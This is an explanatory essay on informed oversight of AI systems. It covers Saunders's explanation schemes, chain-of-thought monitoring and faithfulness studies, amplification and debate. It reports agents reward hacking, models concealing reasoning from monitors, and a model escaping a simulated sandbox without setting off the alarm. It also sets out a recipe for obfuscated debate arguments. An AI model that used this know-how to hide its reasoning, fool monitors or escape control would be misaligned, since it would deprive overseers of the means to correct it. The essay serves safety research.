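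The explanation doesn't have to name the source every time. If it does so with probability $p$, copying earns $8(1 - p)$ on average, so the original essay earns more whenever $p$ is above one quarter.

But training on $B$ also favours whichever copies the explanation tends to miss. Suppose the agent has two ways of disguising a book, and its explanations name the source 90% of the time for the first and 10% of the time for the second. Copies of the first kind score 0.8 on average and copies of the second kind score 7.2, so training moves the agent towards the second. The explaining part then has to learn to expose those copies, while the writing part is already being rewarded for a newer disguise.

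The outcome depends on which is easier to learn, and nothing in the scheme makes explaining easier. If one network both writes the essay and explains it, the training signal for the essay also works against the explanation. A change to the weights that made the network worse at recalling where a passage came from would raise the score for copied essays, but the network needs that recall to explain them.

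### Explanations the overseer can reuse

In May 2017, Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* suggested letting the overseer learn from each explanation. The overseer scores an action before reading its explanation, using everything it learned from earlier ones. It then rewards only new information.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ in the essay example. The first time the agent uses a certain disguise, the copy earns 8 because the overseer hasn't yet read the explanation. Naming the source earns another 2 and hiding it earns nothing more, so the agent names it. When the agent tries the same disguise again, the overseer recognises it and gives 0 for the copy and nothing for the explanation, so the original essay now earns more.

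This works only if the agent treats each essay as a separate task. Over ten essays, an agent that never revealed its disguise would earn 80 points. One that revealed it on the first essay and then wrote nine original essays would earn 64, so an agent that planned ahead would not reveal it. Saunders relies on training that gives the agent no reason to do worse now to do better later. MONA tries to do the same within a single long task.

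The explanation must also apply to more than one essay. If it gives only the title of the copied book, the agent can copy any of a million others next time. A description of the disguise is more useful, because the overseer can look for it in every later essay. Saunders thought the overseer could do some of this generalising itself, for instance by examining a record of the agent's computation for signs that accompany the disguise.

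The scheme rewards the agent for finding new disguises until it runs out of them. A new trick with a good explanation earns 10 points, while honest work earns 6. Software companies similarly pay outsiders to report security holes. This incentive is reasonable during training, when nobody uses the essays, but it is a poor one for an agent already working on a hospital's servers.

Saunders listed three weaknesses in his scheme. The agent gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which gives a learning algorithm very little to learn from. The agent may also be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it well enough, and during that time nobody could detect that anything was wrong. Finally, the scheme doesn't help with deceptions that have no general explanation. He argued that if every deception can eventually be explained, the agent becomes aligned "in the limit",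 but that doesn't tell developers when they could rely on it.

### A toy model with a known secret

Researchers can't easily test such schemes on real tasks, because they don't know what the agent knows. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders designed an experiment in which they would know this.

The agent's task is to rewrite records so that they stay close to the originals but give no clue to one sensitive fact. In loan applications, for example, the fact might be the applicant's nationality. The overseer gets a batch of rewritten records with the nationality marked on half of them, and tries to predict it for the other half. The worse the overseer's predictions, the higher the agent's reward.

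Saunders then gives the agent a second goal that makes it misbehave on purpose. It must hide the nationality in the rewritten records in a way that a network of its own can still read. He expected the agent to find a code that this network could read and the overseer could not, although the result might depend on the weight given to each goal.

The agent's network can serve as its explanation, because the overseer can run it on the same records. If the overseer guesses right 55% of the time and the agent's network 95%, the overseer has been missing 40 percentage points of accuracy. Saunders also wanted the agent to choose how honest to be, by handing over a copy of its network with as much random noise added to the weights as it liked. Researchers could then see which rewards lead it to hand over a copy without noise.

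A reader who replied to the proposal liked the idea but thought researchers would need to understand networks much better before an overseer could make much use of such a copy. In the toy example, the overseer knows what to ask because everyone knows that nationality is the secret. An overseer of real work would still have to think of the right question, even with the agent's entire network.

### Reasoning that nobody grades

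Language models have since begun to produce a kind of explanation that developers did not design for that purpose. Reasoning models are language models that learn, through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model has little to gain by keeping anything out of its chain of thought.

An agent doesn't lose points for writing "adapt the plot of this novel" in its notes, so the trade-off in the essay example doesn't arise. A second AI system, called a monitor, can read the notes and flag suspicious ones. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from most of the leading AI developers and several safety organisations called this a "unique opportunity for AI safety".

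They give two reasons why the notes might reveal what matters. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks they have to. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. A late layer can send its result back to an early one only by helping to write a word that the model then reads as new input. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the written text at some point.

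This second argument covers some kinds of hidden knowledge much better than others. An agent that finds a clash in a contract by working through hundreds of pairs of clauses probably has to write some of that search down. An agent that recalls a novel it read in training, or sees at a glance that a stream of bits is an attack, may need no written steps. Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning can look harmless while the incriminating part happens inside the network. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

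Monitors have found that models exploiting flaws in their training tasks often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs.

But during training, an overseer would want to lower the reward when the notes revealed a copied source, as well as read them. Korbak and colleagues warn that directly shaping the reasoning like this might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. They add that it could also make models reason more safely and help supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They ask for more research on which effect is larger.

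### Do models write down what influenced them?

A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read those steps directly from the network, so researchers look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

One method is to plant a hint. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a note suggesting an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the note, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such experiments, including one in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

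With a gap that wide, a single faithfulness score for a model doesn't mean much. The first number might reassure an overseer, since the model mentioned the hints a person would most want to hear about. The second is more worrying, because an overseer judging a copied essay needs to know about tips that lead an agent to a good-looking answer.

In another experiment in the review, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. The experiment tested only one kind of hint, in which the user seems to favor a particular answer.

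Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the question is reversed, with a different plausible argument each time. Reasoning models were again more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

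Some researchers now prefer to measure monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A text can describe the model's real steps and still leave out the one a monitor needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning the answer needed).

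### Newer models reveal less

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether reasoning models could follow a user's instructions about what to write in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. The models mostly failed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* considers this a good result because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

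Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in reasoning texts of about 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

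OpenAI also ran tests in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. A second model read Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and answered questions about what Astra had done. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote more, most of the difference disappeared.

Two sets of tests were exceptions, and they are the most relevant to informed oversight. In these, the researchers changed something in the task, and the change shifted Astra's answers. But its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale", so the monitor had trouble detecting the change's effect. Similarly, if a doctor prescribes a drug because the patient asked for it and then writes up a sound clinical case, every sentence may be true, but a reviewer can't learn from it why the doctor chose that drug.

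A monitor given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often. That is a real improvement in openness, although OpenAI traced some of the other gains to quirks of the tests.

OpenAI argues that Astra is nevertheless the safer model. It replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding tool, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. But a model that reveals less to the monitor could be flagged less often for the same misconduct, which weakens the comparison. The better results from monitoring actions alone reduce this worry but don't remove it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

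That category is growing. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reported AISI's measurements in December. Without writing out any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested reached about 6 minutes. Each such gain weakens the argument that models must think out loud on hard tasks.

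Monitors that see only actions have also become less effective in some tests. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. Almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps still set off the alarm.

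In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the tests of whether models can control their written reasoning, researchers told the models what to leave out, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it unprompted.

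OpenAI reached a similar forecast from its own experiments. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make written reasoning easier to control. The researchers caution that the ability to reason without writing and the controllability of written reasoning are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

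According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that the model can take more steps before it writes a word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning.

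The company has said it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It names confessions by the model and monitors that read a network's internal activity as possible supplements. If developers rewarded a confession separately from the work, they would be repeating Christiano's fourth attempt, and the confession would have to keep up with whatever the model was learning to conceal in its work.

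### What an explanation has to show

For informed oversight, the score the overseer gives after reading the explanation has to be an efficient estimate in Arbital's sense, so that the agent can't predict whether it is too high or too low. In the notation of the oversight game, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_A\left[\,U(x, y) - B(x, y, z)\,\right] = 0$$

for every action $y$ the agent might choose, together with the explanation $z$ that would come with it.

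An explanation can be useful without giving the overseer the information they need to judge the work. An agent that describes the theme and structure of its essay helps the overseer understand it, and quoting favourable reviews of similar work may convince the overseer that the essay is good. Neither helps the overseer find out whether the essay was copied. Prover-verifier training comes closer to providing that information, but only for claims with a checkable solution.

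Faithfulness is also different from giving the overseer the information it needs to judge an action. Suppose the agent that changed the firewall noticed the exposed payroll server, but the exposure played no part in its choice. A faithful account of how it chose would leave the exposure out, and the overseer would still approve the change. Conversely, if an agent copied its essay from a book, the book's title is enough for the overseer to correct the score, even if it doesn't show how the agent wrote the essay.

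Researchers can test the condition when they have planted the secret themselves, as with a hint or the nationality in Saunders's loan records. An overseer of real work would need to know what the agent knows to see what is missing, so it can't run the same test.

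## Building the overseer from the model it oversees

Developers could try to give the overseer the agent's knowledge by building the overseer out of the agent. Iterated amplification already does this, because the human judge works with copies of the model in training. The argument that such an overseer is informed is short:

1. The overseer is a human working with many copies of the agent's model.
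2. Each copy has the agent's weights, so the same training data shaped it.
3. Those weights contain whatever the agent learned in training.
4. The copies therefore know what the agent knows, and the human can find it out by asking them.

Christiano calls the property the overseer needs "ascription universality". Roughly, a system has it if the beliefs it states contain as much information as anyone could get by attributing beliefs to it in some other way, such as studying its internal workings. Suppose an amplified overseer is universal enough that we would trust its estimates over the agent's and our own. If an agent that maximises reward picks one action over another, the overseer must have rated that action higher, so we should also believe it is better. It is an open question whether a human with copies of the model has this property.

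Such an overseer costs more to run than the agent, but Christiano told Dai that it is affordable if it scores few enough actions. An overseer that costs ten times as much as the agent and scores one action in 100 adds only 10% to the computing bill.

### Inspecting the next version

Hubinger's version of iterated amplification, in which the amplified system inspects the model during training, relies heavily on shared knowledge. The inspector has to describe a situation in which the model would probably do something unacceptable. It doesn't have to produce the situation, because testers can't construct every situation in advance. For example, RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody knew when Hubinger wrote. A model could behave well until it read a text that contained those primes. Testers couldn't write that text, but an inspector could describe the condition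 and work out what the model would do.

A condition can change the model's behaviour only if the model can detect it, so the inspector can ignore any condition the model can't detect. Copies of the model should be able to detect the rest.

The model is penalised for the worst situation the inspector finds. The penalty is the chance that the situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model then misbehaves. If a situation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of arising and the model misbehaves in it half the time, the penalty is 0.05%. This understates the danger when many situations trigger misbehaviour. With 100 situations like this one that never coincide, the total chance of misbehaviour is 5%, but the penalty stays at 0.05% unless the inspector finds a single description that covers them all.

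Hubinger wanted the inspector to start out uncertain about a model and pass the model only if the inspector understood it well enough to have noticed a problem. The inspector could then fail a model without proving it dangerous, but it would also fail a good model that it couldn't understand. The scheme therefore needs capable models that are easy to understand, which Hubinger thought was the most critical condition. Hubinger also warned that an overseer stronger than the model might still miss a deception, because hiding one may be easier than finding it.

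Developers can inspect the model from time to time or apply the penalty throughout training. If they only inspect it from time to time, the model may become deceptive between inspections and start to obscure its reasoning. A constant penalty could stop the deception from developing, but Hubinger noted that it could also produce a model that passes inspection only because training optimised it to pass.

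### Which version should inspect

Copies of the current model share its faults as well as its knowledge. If the model has learned to deceive its developers, the copies advising the human may deceive the human too. Hubinger proposed using an earlier version that the developers already trusted.

Suppose a model needs at least 1,001 training steps to change enough to fool an earlier version. The developers can train for 1,000 steps and then have the earlier version inspect the result. If it finds a problem, it can inspect the version from halfway through those steps, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the start of the problem, and so on. About ten inspections locate the step where the problem began, provided that faults persist once they appear. The developers then go back to the step before it and train differently.

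Building the overseer from the model it oversees works only if training is slow and continuous, so that some earlier version can always oversee the current one. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods were not smooth. Dai was less sure, arguing that people sometimes improve things in jumps, so algorithms that do this must be possible. He imagined ordinary training with added pattern recognisers that notice where training is heading and go straight there.

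Even smooth training can leave the earlier version without a fact it needs. If the model reads one new novel between inspections, its general ability hardly changes, so the earlier version can oversee it as well as before on almost any task. But the earlier version won't recognise a disguised copy of that novel. Developers could give the earlier version everything the model has read since, which would help with the novel but might not help with a skill the model built up from millions of examples.

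### The same weights on a different task

Copies with the same weights as the agent have everything it learned in training, but not what it worked out about the current case. In the contract example, ten copies of the agent comparing random pairs of clauses would probably miss the clash the agent found.

Developers could record the agent's random choices, notes and inputs, then use them to rerun a copy exactly. The copy would find the same clash. But if the agent never wrote the clash down, the copy won't either, and the human will have a second network with the same unreadable numbers inside it.

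The human can also question a copy of the model about the agent's work, but a network does a different computation for each input. A model may draw on a passage from a novel while writing an essay but not when asked whether the essay is original, much as a person can hum a tune without being able to name it.

Developers could train a model to answer such questions. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company, Christiano described a planner and a supervisor that share one network. The planner proposes plans, and a human scores them with the supervisor's help. The supervisor answers the human's questions, such as how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature, and the human rewards answers that seem accurate after further questioning. The planner and supervisor see the same data, including the results of any calculation the planner runs, and training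 shapes the shared network to help with both jobs.

Alfour imagined a supervisor that could judge plans up to a day ahead, and a planner that then learned to plan years ahead. The planner would propose a harmful long-term plan, and the supervisor would approve it. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to do this. The supervisor had learned from the same data and experiments, so he wanted a specific reason why whatever improved the planner wouldn't improve the supervisor too.

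This is a good answer about general ability, but the planner and the supervisor are rewarded for different things. Christiano argued that training can always produce a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, so it will produce a different one only if that one scores better. This can happen whenever the human is mistaken, because an answer that matches the mistake then scores higher than the truth. Christiano said his work focused on cases where the planner understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. Inaccessible information is the part of this problem that no amount of amplification would solve.

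Alfour also expected future systems to do much of their thinking outside the network, in notes and tools, until the network's own beliefs mattered less. Copying the weights would not copy that outside thinking. Christiano's supervisor would see the results the planner got from its tools, but it would still have to understand how the planner interpreted them.

Training also affects what the copies tell the human. Hubinger pointed out that a model trained to win the human's approval, rather than to imitate the amplified system, has an incentive to fool the human. Its copies may hide facts during an inspection. But the same training might make the copies better at providing useful information, which would strengthen the overseer.

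### Knowledge that has no explicit form

Dai suggested giving the overseer access to the agent's past training data. Christiano agreed that the overseer could look for patterns in it, but said it was "very non-obvious" how to guarantee that this would capture everything the agent had learned.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of an attack by adding up 1,000 small signals in the network traffic, each multiplied by a weight learned in training. If the human splits the question into 1,000 parts and gives each part to a copy of the model, each copy will report that its signal is barely suspicious, and the human won't know how to combine the reports. A single copy judging all the traffic can still use the learned weights, but the overseer is then relying on the agent's own opinion and needs some other reason to think that opinion is honest.

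Hubinger gave a more extreme example, in which someone replaces a deceptive system with a table of its output for every input. The table behaves just as the original did, but an inspector would find no plans or beliefs in it, because all the reasoning took place before the table existed. Real models aren't lookup tables, but Hubinger thought distillation, in which a powerful system trains a simpler one, could produce something similar. An inspector would then have to understand how training produced the model as well as how the model works.

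Dai raised a related problem with ordinary training. An agent may follow a line of thought that has nothing to do with deceiving anyone but happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training then reinforces that line of thought because it gets a high reward. Copies of the agent can't warn the overseer, because the agent doesn't know that it is exploiting anything, so the overseer could know everything the agent knows and still give the wrong score.

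Hubinger expected training to be slower and less intelligent than the model, so that the overseer could catch such exploits as they developed. He also thought shared knowledge would defeat the many attacks that depend on the model knowing something its overseer doesn't. Dai answered that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much, and that a slow process with enough computing power might eventually find all the others. Early in amplification, both the model and the overseer are weak, so even a moderately clever training process could outdo them. Hubinger said the human would have to do more at that stage, using tools for understanding simple models. When Dai asked how the overseer could be sure of catching every attack without raising too many false alarms, Hubinger called this a very open question.

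### Producing, recognising and explaining

Researchers can measure part of the difference between what a model knows and what it can tell an overseer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compares a model's ability to produce answers, recognise faulty ones and write critiques that explain the faults. To put recognition and critique on one scale, the researchers have the model write several answers to a question and use each test to pick the best one. The recognition test is a model's prediction of whether an answer is open to criticism. The critique test is how severe a criticism the model can write, with a person checking whether it is valid. The test that picks better answers detects more of the faults in the bad ones.

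Suppose the model's answers score 6 points on average. If the answers picked by the recognition test score 7 and those picked by the critique test score 6.4, the model recognises faults that it can't put into words, and an overseer that relied on the model's critiques would miss them.

On simple tasks, by contrast, the critique test did better. The researchers attribute this to the person who checks the critiques, whose judgement the critique test uses directly. The recognition test uses a model that has learned to predict such judgements imperfectly. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could explain everything it recognised. For a fairer comparison, the researchers replaced the person with a model that predicts how helpful people will find a critique. They expected this replacement to stop mattering for very large models, which should learn people's ratings easily.

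The models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, so the size of the gaps is little guide to current systems. Even with better models, neither test would reward a model for noticing a fault that people can't see, because people supply the labels for the recognition test and check the critiques. A model could do equally well on both tests while producing its answers with knowledge that neither test detects.

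### Mistakes that the judge shares

An overseer built from the agent also inherits its false beliefs. Suppose 10% of an agent's programs contain an error. Half of these errors are slips, and a copy of the agent catches 80% of them. The other half come from a false belief, for instance that a certain library function checks its input for malicious code, and a copy catches only 10% of those. A single copy then misses errors in 5.5% of all programs. Ten copies would catch nearly all the slips, but if they all miss the same errors from false beliefs, about 4.5% of programs would still contain an uncaught error. One unrelated judge that caught 80% of both kinds would miss errors in only 2%.

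These errors don't violate Arbital's condition for a good score, because the agent believes the function is safe and so can't predict that the overseer's score is too high. But training can still favour the error, for instance if the unsafe function makes programs faster.

A judge built from a different model is less likely to share the false belief, but it may not have been trained on the novel that the agent copied. Developers could use both judges and investigate whenever either flags a problem, which would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The human in the amplified overseer could in principle provide an independent view, but in the study by Shi and colleagues, people with the model's help caught fewer of its errors than people without it.

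## Whether AI critics can reveal what the overseer lacks

Copies of the agent that advise the overseer may know about a flaw but gain nothing by mentioning it. Developers can change this by training a critic that is rewarded for each flaw it points out that the overseer confirms. For example, if the agent copied a novel, the critic would be rewarded for naming the novel, even though this lowers the agent's reward.

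In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a change to a program, and a second claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing the calculation. The second disputes one step of the trace, where the program calls a library, and the first quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. A person can then look up the version and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the program.

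### Opposed advocates

Economists have asked when rival parties will tell a decision-maker everything she needs to know. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who present evidence that she can verify. If she is sophisticated and well informed about what they might be hiding, she may not need competition, because she can draw conclusions from silence, as the overseer did with the scanner reports. If she isn't, competition can make up for much of what she lacks when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, though it doesn't generally solve the problem. In one version of this condition, summarised in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), some party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

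A critic meets this condition when a program has a security hole. When the program has none, the agent has an incentive to show this but can't prove it, so the overseer has to rely on the critic finding no hole. Suppose 10% of programs have a hole and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 1% if it catches 90% of holes, but only to about 9% if it catches 10%.

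Rivals may also search harder than a neutral investigator would. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a principal who can't see how hard people search for evidence and can base their pay only on her final decision. Suppose she wants to know whether a program has a serious flaw and whether it has a serious merit. Each search costs $c$ and succeeds half the time. She approves the program if she learns only of a merit, rejects it if she learns only of a flaw, and otherwise leaves the matter open.

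Suppose the overseer pays a neutral investigator a fee for any decision. One search earns the fee half the time. Two searches also earn it half the time, because finding both facts leaves the matter open, so the investigator stops after one. If she instead pays one advocate for approval and another for rejection, each wins a quarter of the time by searching and never wins otherwise. If a search costs $c$, a fee of $4c$ is enough to make both of them search.

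Competition can also reduce what people learn. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies sell rival drugs, each with a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the rest buy only a drug that will probably work. If one company lets patients find out whether its drug works for them and the other doesn't, the first sells to 20% of patients and the second to 40%. If neither does, each sells to 25%, and if both do, each sells to 34%. Each company sells more by withholding the information whatever the other does, so both withhold it, although both would sell more if both revealed it.

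The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would then gain by exposing its rival. A critic similarly needs to examine the agent's work as well as argue for its own answer. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out the other side with useless messages, which is a harder condition for AI debaters to meet.

### Naming the copied book

A critic can help an overseer catch plagiarism, because the title of the copied book is a short proof that the overseer can check. In the earlier example, an original story scored 6 and a disguised copy scored 8, and an overseer working alone had to compare each story with more than 250,000 books to make copying score lower on average than original work. Suppose a critic can't identify the source but can list 100 candidates, and the list includes the source for 30% of copies. The overseer then makes 100 comparisons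 per story, the average copy scores 5.6, and the agent does better by writing an original story.

To discourage guessing, developers could give the critic 1 point for a confirmed source and subtract 0.002 points for each title it lists. A list of 100 titles with a 30% chance of including the source then scores 0.1 points on average, while a random list of the same length loses almost 0.2.

The critic must still recognise the source. A model trained on the novel may do so, but one that wasn't has to search for the source, as the overseer does. If the critic succeeds and the agent stops copying, the critic also has nothing left to catch, so developers might have to plant copied stories to maintain its skill.

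### Flaws the critic can't prove

Some flaws have a short proof, such as the string $z$ in Christiano's oracle model, that the critic can't find. Making the critic as capable as the agent doesn't help, because the agent started from $z$ and the critic has to work backwards to it.

Other judgements have no short proof. Barnes and Christiano suggested in *Debate update* (2020) that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate can check the first kind. But an expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence in an answer even when the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could verify.

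Suppose the critic weighs many faint signals in network traffic and puts the chance of an attack at 95%, while the agent puts it at 5%. Each can offer the judge little more than its number. The judge could compare how often each has been right about past attacks, but would then be trusting the critic's intuition on a new case without checking it.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

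Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. The researchers found ways to counter many dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater made a vague statement and later chose a convenient meaning for it, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at that point.

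"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) offers no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong.

Suppose an agent argues in 1,000 steps that a bridge design is safe, and one of the steps is false. The critic has good reason to think the bridge will collapse, but every step looks sound to it, so it can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge has time to check ten steps, which gives a 1% chance of finding the false one.

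Now suppose the bridge is safe, all 1,000 steps are true, and a dishonest critic says that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge again checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong. If the judge initially thought the two cases were equally likely, this only lowers their probability that the bridge is unsafe from 50% to 49.7%.

A dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic, where "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim F:

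1. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first is.
2. The debater then defends each of these two claims. To defend a claim X, the debater picks a new statement B, as likely to be true as false, and makes two new claims: Y, which is "if B, then X", and "if Y, then X". If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. There are now four new claims, and exactly one is false.
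3. The debater keeps defending the newest claims as in step 2. After ten rounds there are 1,024 of them, and exactly one is false. An opponent who can't settle the chosen statements can do no better than guess which.

Both debaters can be certain that a conclusion is false even when the opponent can't show which claim in the argument is wrong. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding its factors. A debater who says that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. To show which claim is false, the opponent would have to factor the number, which is practically impossible if the number is well chosen.

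Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about physics, where the honest arguments were also long and depended on every step. One unfinished honest argument already had about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

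A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that the honest debater's reason might be a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that this approach makes things messy, which is hard to convey to a judge in a debate. Barnes and Christiano also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, so their experiments don't show how often a skilled critic would fail.

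The same problem can affect iterated amplification. If a person splits a question into parts that the model can't answer, the combined answer may be wrong even though no part looks wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find a single mistake in it, or robust enough that only many mistakes would overturn it. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

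### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this problem with a different game, prover-estimator debate. The agent plays the prover and the critic plays the estimator. The estimator only has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and doesn't have to find the mistake.

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
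2. The prover breaks the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator says how likely they are to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and may claim that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error if it names the direction correctly, and loses points if it gets the direction wrong. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. Before the last round, the estimator also loses points if its probability for a claim is inconsistent with its probabilities for the parts of that claim.

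Suppose an argument has ten steps, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says 90% is too low. If a person judges that step, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. In the older form of debate, the critic would usually have lost because it couldn't point to the false step.

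If all ten steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives each a 90% chance, the prover gains 0.1 every time. The scores can therefore distinguish the sound argument from the obfuscated one, even when a single debate can't.

The difference shrinks as an argument comes to depend on more steps. If 1,000 steps must all be true, a dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion while doubting each step by only 0.1 percentage points, and the honest prover gains almost nothing by exposing such a small error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong. An argument is $\rho$-stable if

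$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

A chain of ten steps that must all be true has $\rho = 10$, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion false every time. If the claim is instead that most studies find that a drug works, and 400 of 600 do, about 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn it. That is a one-in-four chance of error for each, so $\rho = 4$. It would still be 4 with 4,000 of 6,000 studies.

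Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with $d$ rounds. An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim in it, earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator. And for every prover there is an estimator, using computing power comparable to the prover's, that holds the prover's average score to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

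where $\eta$ is a small error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed score is only about 0.0002. Developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal. If they split claims ten ways and checked parts at random, they would need about 100,000 to find a single flaw.

The second result holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or neither side can solve its subclaims. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones, so an argument's stability affects how useful the method is but not how safe it is. The protocol may reject a mathematical proof, for example, because one bad step invalidates the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and use the new game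 for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

This theorem falls short of a working method in three ways. The person must judge the final subclaim correctly, so the protocol doesn't correct systematic human errors. The prover must break its answer into subclaims, which a model that relies on trained intuition may be unable to do. The bound on the estimator's computing power contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

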